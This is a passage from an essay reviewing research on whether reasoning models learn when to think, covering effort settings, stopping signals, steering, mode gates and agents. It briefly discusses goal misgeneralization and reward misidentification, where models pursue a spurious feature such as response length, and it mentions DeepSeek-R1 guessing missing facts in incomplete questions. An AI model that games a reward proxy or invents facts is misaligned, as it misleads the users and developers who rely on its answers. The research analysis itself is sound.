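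In 95.5 per cent of its attempts at the incomplete school questions, R1's thinking expressed doubt that the question could be solved, on average at about the second step. R1 then went back over the question, guessed what the user had meant and repeated itself. More thinking could add little by then, but the doubt rarely led R1 to stop.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit came from rewarding accuracy and format without enough pressure to be brief, but they didn't test this on R1. They did show that it spreads easily. After fine-tuning on only 50 of R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote more on both complete and incomplete questions, and abstained less often. R1's rewards were mostly verifiable, and a preference judge might have marked a response down after noticing an invented number.

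### Thinking length and human response times

Another test is whether models spend the most effort on the problems that take people longest. *The cost of thinking*, from MIT News, describes an experiment led by Andrea Gregor de Varda and other MIT researchers, who gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem. They timed the people and counted the models' thinking tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, while ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids, took the most of both. The models had learned from rewards for correct answers.

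*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's thinking length correlated with human response time at 0.97 across seven kinds of problem, though this figure rests on only seven points. Within each kind, the correlation averaged 0.57. The models' designers hadn't aimed to match people, so the match seems to be emergent.

The match with human times shows that thinking length tends to rise with difficulty, but not that it tracks the benefit of thinking. A problem may be hard for people but easy for a model that has seen it thousands of times. Under a policy that tracks benefit, thinking length should differ from human times wherever the model's abilities differ from people's. An almost perfect match could therefore be a bad sign, since it would suggest that thinking length doesn't depend on the model's own strengths.

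People and models could also be responding to the same surface features. A sum with three numbers takes longer than one with two, but it also looks longer. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. Unlike the form of a logic puzzle, the form of such a problem doesn't reveal how hard it is. Arthur still found that models thought longer on problems that took people more effort, and that models and people tended to make similar mistakes. These findings make a simple reliance on form less likely, but they don't show whether the extra thinking helped.

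Hu and Wang came closer to a matched pair with arithmetic. The sums 41 + 38 and 47 + 38 have the same number of digits, but only the second needs a carry. People took longer on sums with carries when they were written in numerals, but not reliably when they were written in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in its thinking length, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did not. The number of digits can't explain this pattern. However, a carry adds a step to the calculation, which could lengthen the thinking without any separate decision to spend more effort.

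A model that always thinks, and always follows the same procedure until it finishes, can produce long thoughts on hard problems and short ones on easy problems without deciding whether to think. This is a problem for any test that uses length to study that decision.

A direct test of whether a model's decisions to think reflect its own ability would measure how much each model gains from thinking on the same prompts, then check whether its decisions follow those gains more closely than they follow another model's gains. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* reports the closest result so far. Thinking rates shifted in opposite directions in its larger and smaller models, but the paper compares overall rates, not choices on individual prompts.

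### Changing the price

Hu and Wang also varied the effort setting of the two GPT-OSS models. If low effort acts as a heavy penalty on thinking, a policy that tracks the benefit of thinking should keep most of it for the problems where it helps most and cut it elsewhere. The correlation with human response times across six tasks was about 0.89 at low, medium and high effort. Hu and Wang conclude that training had already fixed how the models divided their effort between problems, and that the setting acts mainly as an upper limit.

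The setting hardly changed the length of thinking, and on arithmetic the change was negligible, so this was a weak test of how the model responds to a penalty on thinking. Hu and Wang point out that an unchanged match is weak evidence if the setting had no real effect, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. Correlation is also the wrong measure here. They used logarithms of length, so a model that halved its thinking on every problem, whether or not that thinking was useful, would have exactly the same correlation.

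According to Hu and Wang, an earlier study by Vankov and colleagues found that changing GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting made almost no difference to accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote lengthy reasoning even for "2 + 2". Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model had learned templates for how much to write. The carry results are hard to explain with one crude template, but they fit a model that has learned a separate procedure for each kind of sum.

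An instruction can also act as a kind of penalty on thinking. Aggarwal and colleagues added a request not to overthink to the prompts for several Qwen3 models. Average thinking fell by 23 per cent on the simple set, with no loss of accuracy, and by 6 per cent on the hard set, where accuracy fell from 43.1 to 42.0 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect from a policy that tracks the benefit of thinking. But the models cut more tokens per question on the hard set, 783 compared with 346, and they could have produced the same percentages by dropping a few optional checks on every question. A better test would state a numerical penalty for thinking, vary it over a wide range, and record which prompts the models stopped thinking about first.

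### Signals inside the model

A model can act on the benefit of thinking only if its internal activity carries information about that benefit. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict a property such as whether a problem is difficult or an answer is correct. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as the earlier findings on abstention illustrate. A probe for difficulty can also succeed by detecting the prompt's topic or length, so it needs the same matched prompts as any other test.

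Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, used the probabilities of a model's outputs instead of a probe. They first checked where the right answer appeared in correct solutions to MATH-500 problems. Each of three models continued reasoning after that point in more than half of these solutions. One model reached the answer in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

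Huang and colleagues kept several partial lines of reasoning instead of sampling just one, and continued those with the highest average log probability over all their tokens so far. They tried this on 100 MATH-500 problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 |
| Search by the probability of the latest token | 79% | 2,129 |
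| Search by the probability of the whole line of reasoning | 92% | 2,609 |

In the most successful version, the end-of-thinking token was usually the top-ranked next token as soon as it became a candidate. The researchers conclude that the model has an implicit signal for when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides it. They built a faster method, SAGE, which compares whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens.

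The search shows that the model's probabilities contain useful information about short, correct reasoning, but it doesn't isolate knowledge of when to stop, because a search that considers several lines of reasoning can also find a better one. The count of redundant steps has a different problem, since the researchers knew the right answers and the model didn't. Suppose a model has reached an answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right, and a check would correct half of any mistakes. The check raises expected accuracy by 0.1, so it is worth doing even with a penalty of 0.05, although it will look redundant four times out of five.

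To see whether a model could learn to use this information, Huang and colleagues trained several models with verifiable rewards, replacing two of the eight sampled outputs for each problem with outputs from SAGE. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 94.4 to 95.0 per cent, while its average output fell from 5,640 tokens to 3,015. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy was 93.6 per cent and the average output was 4,470 tokens. The reward had no term for length, but selecting short, high-probability outputs is a form of direct training. As with the choice of mode, the model learned to give shorter outputs once training supplied good short examples. The experiment tested when to stop reasoning, but not whether to start.

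### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of internal activity. The researchers asked what a thinking model learns that its base model, the version before training to reason, could not already do. They rebuilt the difference from reasoning steps that the base model can already carry out and a classifier that determines when to use each one.

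The researchers first collected sentences from the thinking models' reasoning and recorded the models' internal activity for each one. A small sparse autoencoder, a network that describes this activity using only a few features at a time, sorted the sentences into five to 15 categories for each model. A language model then gave the categories names such as "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results". When the researchers repeated the sorting for one model from five random starting points, 93 per cent of the features matched on average.

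Next, they ran the thinking model's text through the base model and found the places where the two models predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a fixed pattern that shifts the base model's internal activity towards that kind of reasoning. A small network set the strength of the shift.

The resulting hybrid lets the base model write the solution while the thinking model runs alongside. Wherever the two disagree about the next token, the classifier reads the thinking model's activity, picks a category and adds the matching vector to the base model. The measure of success is

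recovery = (hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (thinking accuracy − base accuracy)

On GSM8K, for instance, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model got 69.5 per cent right, the hybrid 95.5 per cent and the thinking model 97.2 per cent. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94 per cent of the gap between the base and thinking models. The next table shows recovery for all nine pairs of models, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of mathematics problems.

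| Thinking model | Training | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Imitating R1 | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Imitating R1 | −3% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Imitating R1 | 19% |
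| R1-Distill 32B | Imitating R1 | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 20% |

The four models trained only by reinforcement learning averaged about 76 per cent. The four trained only by distillation, which means imitating another model's reasoning, averaged about 8 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues give 11 per cent for distilled models, but that figure seems to include QwQ-32B. Differences in the size of the gap don't explain the contrast. On MATH-500, the base model was about 35 points behind both of the 32-billion-parameter thinking models trained by a single method, but steering gained 21 points with Open-Reasoner-Zero and only five with R1-Distill.

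The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning it already has, while imitation also teaches new kinds of reasoning. A plain-language summary on the conference page for *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* calls the failure with distilled models proof of new skills, but the paper allows that the steering vectors may just have been worse for those models. An experiment that Hu and Wang cite also found a difference between the two kinds of training. Distilled models' thinking lengths had an average correlation of 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they learned from.

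In the hybrids, the timing of the steering and the type of reasoning both mattered. On the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, full steering recovered about 77 per cent of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the type of reasoning at random cut this to 20–28 per cent. Steering at random places recovered −8 per cent for the smaller pair and 28 per cent for the larger one.

One reason for caution is that the experiment uses the thinking model throughout. The thinking model processes the problem and the solution so far, and where it differs from the base model, the base model may be about to make a mistake. Marking these places provides a strong hint, even if the correction can only be one of a few fixed vectors. Venhoff and colleagues argue that such vectors, applied to about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning, could not carry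 the answers themselves. This seems right, but identifying where to intervene may already require much of the thinking model's ability.

The study also concerns a different decision from whether to reason at all. The thinking models were already reasoning, and the classifier picked when to verify a result or apply a formula within that reasoning. A model could make those choices well and still reason when it doesn't need to, such as before replying to every greeting.

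The study isn't evidence about preference training either. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers used a verifiable reward, a rule-based check that the final answer was correct. The R1-Distill models learned from R1's written reasoning, without a reward. QwQ-32B's training mixed imitation with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its result what effect any reward had. If preference rewards work the same way, they too might teach a model when to use abilities it already has, but nobody has shown this by the same method.

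Venhoff and colleagues say that reinforcement learning teaches "heuristics", by which they mean whatever determines when a kind of reasoning should start, as opposed to the reasoning itself. A policy that perfectly tracked the benefit of reasoning would count as a heuristic in this sense, so the word doesn't imply that they found a cue-based rule. The random-placement test shows that the timing improves accuracy on these mathematics problems, but the timing of either a good policy or a well-fitted set of cues would improve it too. The researchers were trying to find out where the ability to reason comes from, and their experiments don't establish whether the timing follows benefit or cues.

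### Can enough heuristics make a policy?

One could object that a policy that tracks the benefit of thinking is only a large collection of heuristics, since a language model has to base any decision on the text it receives. A model that had learned thousands of cues, with exceptions to each, might think about the nurses' rota however the user phrased the request, and it would be odd to say that this model hadn't learned when to think.

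The objection is correct for a fixed set of prompts. Someone could keep adding exceptions to the keyword rule until it picked exactly the 40 hard prompts and scored 0.87. No test of its choices on those prompts would then distinguish it from the perfect chooser.

The perfect chooser and the extended keyword rule behave differently when conditions change. If the penalty for thinking rises to 0.5, the perfect chooser stops selecting thinking and scores 0.73, while the rule still triggers thinking on 40 prompts and scores 0.69. If the penalty returns to 0.05 and further training raises the model's direct accuracy on the hard prompts to 80 per cent, thinking no longer helps. The perfect chooser again stops selecting it and scores 0.89, while the rule keeps triggering it and scores 0.87.

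Heuristics could include cues for the price and for the model's ability, but every change would then require a new adjustment to each rule, and training would have to supply examples of all of them. A model that compared the estimated benefit with the price would only need to update one or the other. Interventions could reveal this difference even where behaviour does not. Raising a shared estimate of the benefit should make the model think more about rotas, proofs and recipes, whereas strengthening one heuristic should affect only prompts that contain its cue.

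Real models may fall between these extremes. One might handle any rewording of a request but ignore how much compute thinking takes, or respond to the compute but misjudge its own ability. Whether a model has a policy or a set of heuristics therefore depends partly on which changes are considered, and anyone who claims that it tracks the benefit of thinking should specify which changes it was tested on.

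## Whether the decision carries over to new conditions

Models are rarely used under the conditions they were trained in. Users may bring new kinds of task or need answers faster than training required. Further training may change what the model can do without thinking. A model that learned from single questions may have to work through a long task with tools. The table shows how a benefit-tracking policy and a cue-based heuristic for when to think, both learned from mathematics problems, would respond to each change.

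| Change | Example | Benefit-tracking policy | Cue-based heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kind of task | Checking a contract for contradictions | Thinks, because a direct answer would miss some | Thinks only if the contract looks like mathematics, for instance because its clauses have numbers |
| New price | A voice assistant, where every second of silence matters | Gives up thinking where it helps least | Thinks on the same prompts as before |
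| Changed ability | Further training makes direct arithmetic reliable | Stops thinking about arithmetic | Keeps thinking about it |
| Long task with tools | Booking a trip in 20 steps | Thinks when it needs a new plan | Thinks at every step, or at any step that shows figures |

### A gate trained on mathematics

In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used mathematics to train the decision about whether to reason, then tested it on code and science. They call the method root-token policy optimization because its final stage trains only the first token after the marker that opens the thinking block. In Qwen3, one token in that position starts the thinking and another leaves the block empty, so the choice of token determines whether the model reasons.

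The researchers chose mathematics because it let them measure how much thinking helps a particular model on a particular problem. They could sample responses in both modes and check the answers automatically. With open-ended requests, it may be unclear which answers are correct.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of its own correct solutions in each mode. They then took about 1,000 problems, half easy and half hard, and sampled eight responses to each problem in each mode. The reward for a response was the number of correct answers among the eight in its mode on that problem. This verifiable reward trains the decision directly.

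However, as the paper describes it, the algorithm compares each mode's responses with responses in the same mode to other problems in the batch, rather than comparing the two modes on the same problem. Suppose direct responses average four correct answers out of eight, with a standard deviation of 3, and thinking responses average six, with a standard deviation of 2. On one problem, thinking raises the number of correct answers from two to three. The direct responses then receive a normalized score of −0.67 and the thinking responses −1.5. If the model was equally likely to choose either mode, the update makes it more likely to answer directly, even though thinking helped. The signal partly reflects how hard a problem is compared with the others, rather than the benefit of thinking about it.

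The table compares the trained gate with a random choice that turns on thinking equally often. The scores for the random choice are calculated from the original model's scores in each mode.

| Test | Direct | Thinking | Thinking rate with gate | Random choice at that rate | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.1 | 96.6 | 25.0% | 87.2 | 90.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.4 | 74.4 | 56.4% | 53.0 | 52.9 |
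| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 64.8 | 53.1% | 44.2 | 42.5 |
| Code and science, average | 34.9 | 54.2 | 61.0% | 46.7 | 45.4 |

The gate beat random choice on MATH-500 but not on either AIME test. The model thought about twice as often on AIME as on MATH-500, which is the right direction, but it still skipped thinking on more than 40 per cent of AIME problems, even though thinking roughly tripled accuracy there. On code and science, the gate did slightly worse than random choice. The comparison is rough because training changed the scores in each mode by up to about a point and each AIME test has only 30 problems.

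Some of the training carried over to code and science. After fine-tuning alone, the model averaged 30.7 on these subjects when it chose its own mode, worse than the 34.0 it scored when it always answered directly. Training the gate on mathematics raised the average to 45.4, about the same as choosing the mode at random.

Results also varied between models. Qwen3-1.7B thought on 31.8 per cent of MATH-500 problems and 93.8 per cent of AIME 2024 problems. EXAONE4-1.2B, a small model from LG, thought on 25.5 per cent of MATH-500 and only 21.9 per cent of AIME 2024, although thinking had helped it about twice as much on AIME. Kim and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on the dataset, and suggest that developers may need to adjust the gate for each one. A policy that tracked the benefit of thinking would need much less adjustment.

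### Transfer of skill

Other studies show that training on mathematics can improve a model's performance in other areas, but this doesn't show that the model's decisions about when to reason carry over too. A model may get better at science questions because it reasons better, yet still reason unnecessarily before replying to "hello".

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a verifiable reward. They measured transfer with an index:

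transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The index was 79.6 for other reasoning tests and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning. But relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting point, and nearly nine tenths of the gain on the other reasoning tests came from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7.

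In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model on the same collection of mathematics problems. They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3, Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
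| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Simple constraints (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

In the second study, the base model scored 54.3 on the planning test before any training, so most of the large gain in the first study probably reflects how the researchers ran the test. The two studies also had conflicting results on whether training on mathematics helped or harmed Qwen3 on IFEval and HaluEval. Gemma got slightly worse at planning and science, where Qwen3 improved. Skill does transfer, but it's hard to predict which tasks will improve.

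Cheng and colleagues attribute these mixed results to changes in which strategies the model chooses. They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen3 before and after training, and had a language model group the responses by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the model used three methods before training and only binary search afterwards. In their theory, performance on a new task falls if training favoured only strategies that don't work on it, because the strategies that do work have become less likely.

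The same theory could explain how a habit of thinking spreads to similar prompts, as in the earlier calculation, but both studies measured skill, not how often the models thought unnecessarily. In the experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, models trained on mathematics scored poorly on chat, but those scores too measured the quality of responses.

### Long tasks with tools

An agent here is a language model that works in turns, taking an action such as a search or a purchase and then seeing the result. A plan it makes in turn two may still apply in turn six, so the benefit of thinking again depends on its earlier thinking as well as on the latest result.

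Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, a different team from the one that studied strategies, estimated this benefit from successful runs. They deleted all the thinking after a certain turn, had the model choose each later action again four times, and counted how often it picked the original action. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others supported several. This test takes a lot of computing, so the researchers looked for a cheaper measure:

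drop = log P(original action, with all thinking) − log P(original action, with later thinking deleted)

They averaged each log probability over the tokens in the action. When the drop was small, the model usually picked the original action again.

Their training method, RACE, uses this measure to trim successful runs. Starting at the second turn, it deletes a turn's thinking if the deletion doesn't make that turn's action or any later action much less probable. For the fine-tuning data, the limit was a drop of 0.001 per token, so a single deletion could reduce the probability of a 20-token action by at most about 2 per cent.

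The measure resembles the value of computation, which is zero for a thought that can't change the agent's choice. But it only tests whether thinking supports the action the agent took. The measure would count a thought as necessary even if deleting that thought led to a different action that worked equally well. It also can't show where more thinking would have led to a better action.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on trimmed runs and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task. In successful runs, they stopped the algorithm from reinforcing thinking that could be removed and trained the model to close its thinking block at those turns. This directly trains the model's decision about when to think. The table compares RACE with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO in four environments, and its token counts are thinking tokens per task.

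| Environment | Success, ordinary | Tokens, ordinary | Success, RACE | Tokens, RACE | Turns without thinking, RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 74.6% | 2,073 | 73.3% | 1,403 | 69.7% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 52.0% | 2,702 | 53.4% | 535 | 55.7% |
| Using apps (AppWorld) | 65.3% | 3,545 | 65.1% | 1,900 | 52.2% |
| Searching for facts (DeepSearch) | 35.8% | 2,163 | 35.0% | 822 | 5.8% |

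RACE cut thinking by a third to four fifths with almost no loss of success. In the science tasks, the model skipped thinking on most turns, but when it did think, it thought for longer than it had after fine-tuning alone. In the search tasks, it thought on nearly every turn, but more briefly. This difference could be sensible, because each search brings new text to assess, whereas carrying out a plan in a simulated laboratory may need little new thought.

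The researchers trained a separate model for each of the four environments, so these results don't show that one policy adapted to all four. Each model could have learned a rule that works only in its own environment. To test transfer, researchers could run the shopping model in the apps without further training and check whether it still thinks at the right turns.

When the researchers took the model fine-tuned on trimmed runs and rewarded it only for success, thinking increased in all four environments. In WebShop it rose from 1,232 to 2,670 tokens per task. Success was within 2.3 percentage points of RACE's in every environment, so the extra thinking achieved little. A preference reward that ignores how much the model thinks could also undo earlier training to think less, though the reward in this experiment came from automatic checks of success.

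Cheng and colleagues also noticed that several large models trained without RACE sometimes acted without thinking. They suggest that this behaviour can emerge in capable agents, though the models' developers could also have trained it directly, as Anthropic did with Claude's effort levels.

### A new price or a new ability

A model can adapt to a new penalty for thinking only if it has some information about that penalty. Suppose every training prompt carries the same penalty of 0.05. A model that thinks whenever the benefit exceeds 0.05 gets no more reward than one that has memorised which kinds of prompt to think about, so the reward does not favour the more flexible rule. A developer could instead vary the penalty and state it in each prompt. To check whether the model had learned the flexible rule, the developer would then need to test it with a penalty outside the range used in training.

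Kim and colleagues adjusted their gate after training, which is close to changing the penalty on thinking. The gate gives a probability of responding directly, and the model skips thinking only if this exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.90 increased Qwen3-8B's thinking rate on mathematics from 38.1 to 60.0 per cent and its average score from 60.8 to 63.0. This shows how well the gate ranks problems, but not whether a model would respond to a different penalty, because the researchers changed the threshold themselves.

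Even when the model was most confident that it could skip thinking, it was poor at picking the problems where thinking helped least. At the highest threshold, which left only the problems it was most confident about, it still answered 40 per cent of problems directly. Thinking on every problem would have raised the average score from 63.0 to 77.3. This is an average benefit of about 36 points on the skipped problems, compared with 35 points across all problems.

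A change in ability is harder to study, because training that improves a model's direct responses can also change its choice of mode. Researchers could improve the direct responses while leaving the token that selects the mode out of the update, as *AdaCoT* does in later training. If the model's choice depends on an internal estimate of how well it can answer directly, it should then think less often on the problems it has just mastered and as often as before on others.

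Kim and colleagues did not run this test, and neither study of transfer from mathematics measured how models chose whether to think. There are reasons to doubt that these choices improve automatically as models become more capable. For example, on questions without a definite answer, reasoning models abstained less often than the models they were built from.

### Good scores from the wrong rule

A model can earn a high training reward by following a rule that fails later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied cases in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was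 always at the right-hand end of the level.

When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the agent had always earned it by going right as well as by reaching the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level could also find them elsewhere.

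The same could happen with thinking, as in the earlier example of numerals that appeared only in scheduling problems. This is an inference, since the experiments used game-playing agents. A few exceptions in training might be enough to prevent the problem. But the correct rule may be harder to learn than it was in CoinRun, because the agent could see the coin on the screen, while a model has to estimate the benefit of thinking.

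A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less encouraging about exceptions. They trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept relying on the location unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was not always in the corner itself.

Another of their games suggests how thinking could become a habit. The agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Like keys, thinking is useful only as a means to something else. A model trained mostly on problems that need more thought might similarly keep thinking after it has enough information to respond, as DeepSeek-R1 did when a question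 lacked a necessary fact.

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong rule from a correct reward, but in preference training the reward itself can be wrong. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can predict preferences well on familiar examples because it has learned a feature that merely accompanied what the judges wanted. An agent trained on that reward model then pursues the feature instead.

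Length could be such a feature. As in the earlier essay example, a model might learn to think because thinking makes its responses longer, whether or not it improves them. This is also an inference.

The two failures need different tests and remedies. If the reward is right but the model has learned the wrong rule, more varied training prompts can expose the error. A reward model that gives longer responses higher scores will do the same on the new prompts, so more training could make the problem worse. Developers would need people to compare pairs of responses in which the longer one is worse.

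### Preference training compared with imitation

Some evidence suggests that preference training holds up better on unfamiliar prompts than supervised fine-tuning does. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared the two on summarising text and following instructions. Reinforcement learning from a reward model generalised better to inputs unlike those in training, but made the responses less varied. The models are old, and the study measured response quality, not whether the models chose to reason before answering.

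Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast with verifiable rewards. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on correct solutions that a larger model had written with thinking raised its average on mathematics from 27.7 to 49.8, close to the 53.8 it reached with reinforcement learning. But on four tests that need little reasoning, fine-tuning lowered its average from 45.7 to 21.1, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2. A comparison of more than 20 public models showed the same general pattern.

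They attribute the difference partly to how far each method moves the model from where it started. Reinforcement learning changed token probabilities less than fine-tuning did. Their measure of changes in internal activity is less convincing, because on the tests that need little reasoning it was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) and fine-tuning on thinking (38.2), even though the two models' scores differed by 32 points.

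*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found limits to reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning caused broad losses in that study too, but it scored 56.1 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47.3 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also caused losses, including a drop in Qwen3's tool-use score from 30.9 to 22.7.

Staying close to the starting model would help only if that model already chose well when to think. The loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues observed could make a bad habit harder to correct if later training had fewer direct responses to compare with those that used thinking.
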